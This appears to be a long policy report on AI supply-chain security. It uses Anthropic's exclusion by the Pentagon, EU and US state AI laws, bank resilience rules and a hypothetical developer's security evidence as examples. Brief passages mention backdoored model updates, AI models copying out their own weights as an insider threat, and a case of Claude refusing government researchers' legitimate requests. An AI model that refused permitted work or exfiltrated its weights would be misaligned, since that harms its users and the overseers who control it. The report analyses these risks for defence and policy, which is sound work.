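The appeals court's majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of section 3252. It held that section 4713 requires no bad motive, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges relied on Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They also cited a time Claude refused to answer a government agency's researchers, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. That evidence looks weaker in the California ruling, because the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. But the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's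 fear was reasonable, and judges defer heavily to the government on national security.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 also required malicious intent and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of an American news report.

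The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean but conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin found that it retaliated for public criticism. The appeals court found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had led to the exclusion, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The evidence of punishment is strongest for the orders that reached beyond the Pentagon, because a department that merely distrusted Claude had no need to stop an arms manufacturer from using it for payroll. The evidence is weaker for the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems, which the refusal alone could explain.

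For now, the section 4713 designation stands, and an injunction blocks the other designation. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can buy Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, but bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

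Michael has not softened his position. On 20 November he said in a television interview that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out developing weapons and managing battles, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are broader than the two Anthropic insisted on in the negotiations described by the California court. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", which leaves open whether it still uses Claude for other purposes.

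### Whether a right to refuse is a risk or a safeguard

Thayer (2026) puts the Pentagon's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A company may criticise the government and decline its business, but if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool, commanders cannot be certain that the tool will work. Anthropic replies in its petition for a rehearing that the majority's reading of the law could reach every government contractor. That concern is serious because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

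Both sides tend to treat different kinds of limit as if they were the same, although they affect an operation in different ways.

| Limit | Effect during an operation | What the buyer can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the contract | None by itself | Refuse to sign, or negotiate |
| A refusal trained into the model | The model may decline a task, including one that the contract allows | Test the exact version it will use |
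| A filter that the developer operates | The developer can block requests as they arrive | Take over the filter, or agree who can change it |
| A right to stop supplying new versions | The present copy keeps working but grows out of date | Agree a notice period and test a replacement |

A trained refusal can be a security risk, even without bad intent, because it can stop a system from working, which a contractual ban alone cannot do. The Pentagon can measure this risk by testing the model. If testers send it 3,000 varied and legitimate requests and it refuses none of them, they can be about 95% confident that it refuses fewer than one in 1,000. That may be good enough for ordering parts but not for defending a ship against missiles. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical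 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival developers' models are black boxes too, so the Pentagon needs to test them as well.

The danger that most resembles sabotage is a secret change to a new version, which testing may miss, as the experiments with backdoors showed. But a supplier's openness about its limits is no sign that it would make secret changes, and even a supplier that accepts every term could have a spy on its staff.

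Refusals can also protect the customer. If a spy steals an officer's login, a model that refuses to help track thousands of citizens limits what the spy can do with it. The same refusal could stop a dishonest official. But this protection depends on the judgement of a company that nobody elected, and the company could drop it to win a contract. It would be better for Congress to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, because its rules would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Until then, a buyer that cannot accept a supplier's limits can choose another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do. Switching would have dealt with the operational risk without threatening the rest of his company's business.

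Larkfield should list every limit in the contract, say which ones it has trained into the model, and promise not to add any without notice. It should never require a customer to phone for permission during an operation.

### Selling to Britain

The British Ministry of Defence has a similar system for its suppliers. It gives each contract a cyber risk level from 0 to 3, and a defence standard lists the controls the supplier needs at that level. Suppliers must pass suitable requirements on to their subcontractors. Classified work again needs a cleared company and vetted staff. Allies have agreements to recognise some of each other's checks, but Larkfield could not assume its American clearances would be enough.

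The bigger difference is that Britain would be buying from a foreign company. The Pentagon worries that a supplier may refuse a lawful use. British officials have to consider that risk and also the risk that the American government could intervene, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. The British contract should name someone to maintain the system if Larkfield cannot. It should also require Larkfield to apply for any American licence it needs, and to do so before the ministry comes to depend on the model.

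### Larkfield's checklist

Larkfield already has a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, the usual evidence of security for business customers. These two documents would help it meet several of the Pentagon's terms but would not fully satisfy any of them.

| What Larkfield needs | Evidence to show the buyer | What ordinary certification leaves unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud authorisation at the right Impact Level | Authorisation for the exact service on sale | The government's own approval |
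| Data categories for inputs and answers | A list agreed with the department | American rules on controlled information |
| Clearances | A cleared company, and enough cleared engineers to cover absences | Everything |
| CMMC, probably Level 2 | A current assessment of every network with government data | The separate assessment and some of its controls |
| Weights and methods safe from a routine state operation | Results of attacks by independent testers, at every site with a copy | Any test against a named class of attacker |
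| No barred foreign models | Records of how Larkfield trained the model | Everything |
| Safe updates on the isolated network | Signed files, test results and a working old version | Tests for backdoors and changed behaviour |
| Reports of intrusions within 72 hours | A rehearsal that includes the classified channel | The Pentagon's deadline and channel |
| Agreed limits on use | A full list and a measured rate of refusals | Everything |
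| A way out | A tested replacement and a named maintainer | Loss of supply through a government order |

Larkfield should start with the clearances, since Anthropic's took 18 months and engineering work could not have shortened the wait. In the meantime, Larkfield could sell the forecasting model for unclassified work through an authorised cloud provider.

It should also offer the Pentagon the less capable forecasting model already proposed for the ministry. That model would probably face lighter requirements under section 1513.

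## Meeting the law and proving security to outsiders

The framework that section 1513 requires covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires, so Larkfield's bank and hospital customers cannot rely on it. Other laws apply to a developer because of the size of its models or its revenue, whoever its customers are. Most of them require the developer to describe its security but let it choose the level. To judge how good the protection is, a customer therefore needs more evidence than a statement that the developer obeys the law.

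### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring a particular level of security. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55* of the act requires developers of these models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, a passage in the act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft as dangers, and weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure. The preamble only guides how courts interpret the act, but the word "algorithms" suggests that the requirement covers research secrets too.

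"Adequate" is vague, so most large developers rely on the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. A developer that has not signed must still obey the act if it sells such a model in Europe, but it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

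Signatories have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and they must include two kinds.

- Outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code describes them as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They have substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the company.
- Insiders. Examples include senior managers, a senior member of the research team, industrial spies who got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights.

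These are almost the same attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop, and the research organisation METR also recommends at least SL3 in its template for safety frameworks. The Code does not name states, but it requires developers to add any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do. A company whose model writes working attacks would struggle to argue that no intelligence service would be interested in it.

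Anthropic's position looks awkward because it signed the Code, but its own ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, who could easily include a senior researcher. Anthropic may have given a broader goal in confidence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, so a European customer should ask which goal applies.

The Code also requires developers to keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, and review who has access at least every six months. They must also run background checks on people who can reach the weights and look for signs of tampering in training data. Developers can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if they explain why. The Code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the developer judges for itself.

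A model is exempt from the Code's security rules if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on general tests, so a closed model could become exempt soon after release. But open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, and the Code does not explain how to treat a closed model that is worse than they are at most things but better at hacking. The AI Office should treat that model as covered, because one dangerous ability is enough to make it worth stealing. A developer that withdraws a model from sale must still guard the weights until it publishes or deletes them.

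By the time a model goes on sale, the developer normally has to give the AI Office a report that names the attackers it is guarding against, lists its security measures and explains why they are sufficient. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it to. If someone steals the model's weights, the developer must send a first report within five days of learning about the theft. The deadline is two days if the model contributes to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

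The duties began in August 2025. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models that were already on the market, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

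A fine of that size could lead Larkfield to buy hardened storage, which would otherwise cost it $20 million a year more than it saved. If Larkfield's turnover were $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, and a one-in-three chance of that fine each year would offset the $20 million. The AI Office would need enough specialists to make the threat believable.

### California, New York and Illinois

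California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState (2025) calls SB 53 "largely a transparency law". Covered developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders (Mayer Brown, 2025). A closed model's weights still count as unreleased when the developer sells access to the model.

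SB 53 does not set a required level of security. Larkfield could comply by publishing a weak standard and meeting it, although its customers could then see how weak it was. The penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it remains unclear what counts as violating a framework. If a developer promises "appropriate" access reviews rather than one every 30 days, it probably cannot be caught missing one, so the law may encourage vague promises.

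Its reporting rule has a larger gap, because stealing or altering weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, 2025). If a spy copied Larkfield's best model and nobody was killed or injured as a result, this part of the law would not require the company to report the theft.

Advocates of stronger regulation saw New York as the better example. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the version of the state's RAISE Act that legislators had passed, because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and forbade the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final version was signed in March 2026 and takes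 effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California's law, it requires a published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*).

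| | EU AI Act, under the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights |
| Level of security | Enough to stop a capable criminal group and insiders | Chosen and described by the developer | Chosen and described by the developer |
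| Deadline for reporting | 5 days for theft of weights | 15 days, and for theft only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours for incidents covered by the act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois lawmakers have taken up the subject in SB 315. A developer that faces several such laws will probably write one framework to satisfy them all. A template by METR (2025) already marks which parts come from the European Code and which from SB 53.

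### What Washington asks for

The June 2026 executive order on examining models before release is voluntary for developers. R&D World reports that the administration cut the examination period from 90 days to at most 30 and can decide which models the order covers. The order focuses on what a model can do, so a company could pass every test while protecting the model's weights poorly.

The White House later sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft of its framework for these tests. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, called the framework voluntary in name and mandatory in practice. That is plausible, because the government does not need a testing law to pressure a developer that refuses. It has already taken Claude Fable 5 off the market with an export order.

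In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it would not be illegal.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in summer 2026. According to thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, it would turn the California and New York approach into federal law, with published frameworks and incident reports. It would add a power to order emergency shutdowns and a licensing scheme for the very largest developers, but it would not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level. It would also permanently stop states from enforcing their own rules and give enforcement to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, so nobody else could act if that official did nothing. The bill will lapse unless it passes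 before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. This would help contain a model that was attacking outside systems. It would also create a new danger for Larkfield's hospitals, because an intruder who gained control of the switch could stop referral sorting everywhere at once. Congress should require strong protection for any such switch, including approval by at least two people.

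### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators focus on protecting the banks that buy technology, because a failure at one supplier could disrupt many of them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system, then demand documents, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for up to six months. If it rejects a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

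The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Google is a partial exception among the leading developers because its cloud business sells its Gemini models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon is using a designated supplier, but the supervisors oversee Amazon and have no similar authority over the computers where Anthropic trains its models.

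Britain has had a comparable scheme since January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers, which must then test their resilience, report serious incidents to the financial regulators and assess themselves every year. A year after the scheme began, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Both countries' lists can change, so a bank should check the latest ones. Outside finance, developers in Britain can follow the government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, whose baseline principles are also voluntary.

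Larkfield is an unlikely candidate at present because the 30 banks use it for disputed payments and can replace it within a day. That could change if hundreds of banks used its agents to screen every payment.

DORA can help a bank even when regulators have not designated its supplier as critical. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. The most important banks must also undergo realistic simulated attacks at least every three years, and these tests can include suppliers. A bank with these rights should use them before relying on documents from the supplier's sales department.

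### What each kind of evidence can reveal

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The company has an organised way of managing security risks | Systems outside the certified scope, and whether a given attacker would get in |
| Developer's own report | Weaknesses, incidents and plans that outsiders would not know to ask about | Problems the company has not found or prefers to hide |
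| Outside audit | Whether controls exist, and whether they worked in the records examined | Routes that the auditors overlooked or had no permission to examine |
| Simulated attack | Whether a route works, and how soon staff notice | Routes that the testers had no time, skill or permission to try |
| Government inspection | Sites and records closed to customers, checked against secret intelligence | Problems that inspectors lack the expertise to recognise |

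A developer's own report may be the best source on some weaknesses, though it is easy to dismiss because the company wrote it. Anthropic admitted, for example, that its monitor checked only a small part of some internal traffic, which an ordinary certificate would never reveal. Such admissions are more believable than assurances because a company gains little by inventing a weakness.

A failed simulated attack is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Five testers working for two weeks put in about a seventeenth of the effort that the ten-person criminal gang described by RAND would put in over four months. A customer would also need to see 29 independent attempts fail to be about 95% confident that such an attack succeeds less than 10% of the time, and no developer will pay for 29 full operations a year. Testers can learn more from a short test if they start with an ordinary employee's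 password, as if they had already obtained it by trickery, and record how far they get and when somebody notices.

Successful attacks are more useful, because the developer learns which route to close and the customer learns which protection failed.

Government inspectors could see the most, but no Western country regularly inspects developers' security in the way that nuclear regulators inspect power stations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing such inspections in stages. Developers would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the requirements would become stricter as models improved. Auditors would examine the largest data centres, and inspectors might eventually check chips for tampering. Only companies that accepted oversight could buy large numbers of advanced chips, which is a stronger incentive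 than a $1 million fine. The proposal built on reporting rules from a 2023 American executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, so the United States would have to restore the first stage. The EU's confidential reports are the closest current equivalent to that stage.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

Several organisations score the frameworks that developers publish, and busy customers may use the scores instead of reading the documents. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company could have scored 54% by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

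Independent checking was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Many companies promised to act only "as appropriate", or reserved the right to consider a measure, which makes it hard to tell whether they have broken a promise.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their security, and the researchers did not test whether companies kept those commitments. A company with excellent security but a short document would score badly. Protection against theft is also only one part of the assessment. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to devise the benchmark, and some of the scoring is a matter of judgement. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a customer can look up the few that concern containment and ignore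 the total. Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so the 34% is for a document that no longer applies.

### Redactions and confidential review

Developers have good reason to leave details that would help attackers out of public documents. If Larkfield announced that its monitoring did not cover one internal network, a thief would start there. Attackers can also combine details that look harmless separately, such as a list of software versions and a job advertisement naming the building where the weights are. But a developer can give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing weakness it has no plan to fix, and a reader cannot tell such a redaction from a justified one.

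California lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expects companies in New York to redact their frameworks more heavily than their reports on individual models.

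Confidential review can solve much of this problem. An independent specialist reads the full document, interviews staff and checks the controls, under an agreement not to reveal technical details. The specialist then publishes or sends to customers a short statement that contains:

- the class of attacker considered
- the sites and systems examined, and any that the developer refused to open
- the number of serious weaknesses, how long each has been open and how many the developer has repaired
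- whether each redaction protects security or merely the company's reputation

None of this would help a thief much. The review is worth little if the specialist depends on the developer for most of its income, so customers or a regulator should choose the firm and the developer should pay. The reviewers' records also become a target. The AI Office will hold unredacted security reports from most of the leading developers, and a foreign intelligence service that stole them would learn the weak points of all those developers at once. It would be safer to keep the most sensitive details at the developer's site, where officials could read them without taking copies.

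### A bank reads three documents

One of Larkfield's banks asks for proof of its security and receives three documents. The first is an ISO 27001 certificate covering Larkfield's offices and its API service. The second is a self-assessment in which the head of security claims that the company meets SL3. The third is a report from an outside firm that audited Larkfield for six months and found 11 weaknesses, three of them serious. Larkfield has blacked out the descriptions of those three. The audit included a two-week simulated attack in which the testers did not reach the model weights.

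| Document | What the bank may conclude | What it should ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Larkfield manages risks in an organised way at its offices and in the API service | Who has examined the training cluster, the hospitals' cloud site and the store of banks' prompts? |
| Self-assessment | Larkfield is willing to claim SL3 | Which of RAND's measures are missing, and will Larkfield put the claim in the contract? |
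| Redacted audit | Outsiders looked closely enough to find serious problems | What are the three weaknesses, and who has confirmed any repairs? |

The bank does not have enough evidence to conclude that Larkfield meets SL3. Suppose it starts out 50% confident that Larkfield does. The certificate barely changes that, because nearly every company of Larkfield's size has one. If 95% of developers that meet SL3 would claim to, and 60% of those that fall short would too, the self-assessment raises the figure only to about 61%. An independent verdict would be much stronger evidence. If auditors would confirm SL3 at 90% of companies that meet it and wrongly confirm it at 15% of those that do not, their confirmation would raise the figure from 61% to about 90%. The audit that the bank received does not include such a verdict.

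The bank should first ask about harm to itself, which would come mainly from an altered model or a spy who read its prompts. It therefore needs to know at once whether any of the three weaknesses affects the release of new versions or the 30-day store of prompts.

Larkfield could let the bank's specialist read the three descriptions at its offices. But if all 30 banks sent somebody, 30 more people would know where the company was weak. The banks would do better to appoint one reviewer together and split the cost, which for a $600,000 review would be $20,000 each.

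Suppose the reviewer reports that Larkfield has repaired two of the weaknesses, and that outside testers have confirmed the repairs. The third remains, because one administrator can still both approve and release a new version of the model, and could alter it alone if bribed. The bank does not have to leave Larkfield immediately, since its cap on refunds limits the damage. It should stay on the version it has already tested and give Larkfield 30 days to separate the two jobs. If the reviewer cannot confirm the repair by then, the bank should move its disputes to the second supplier.
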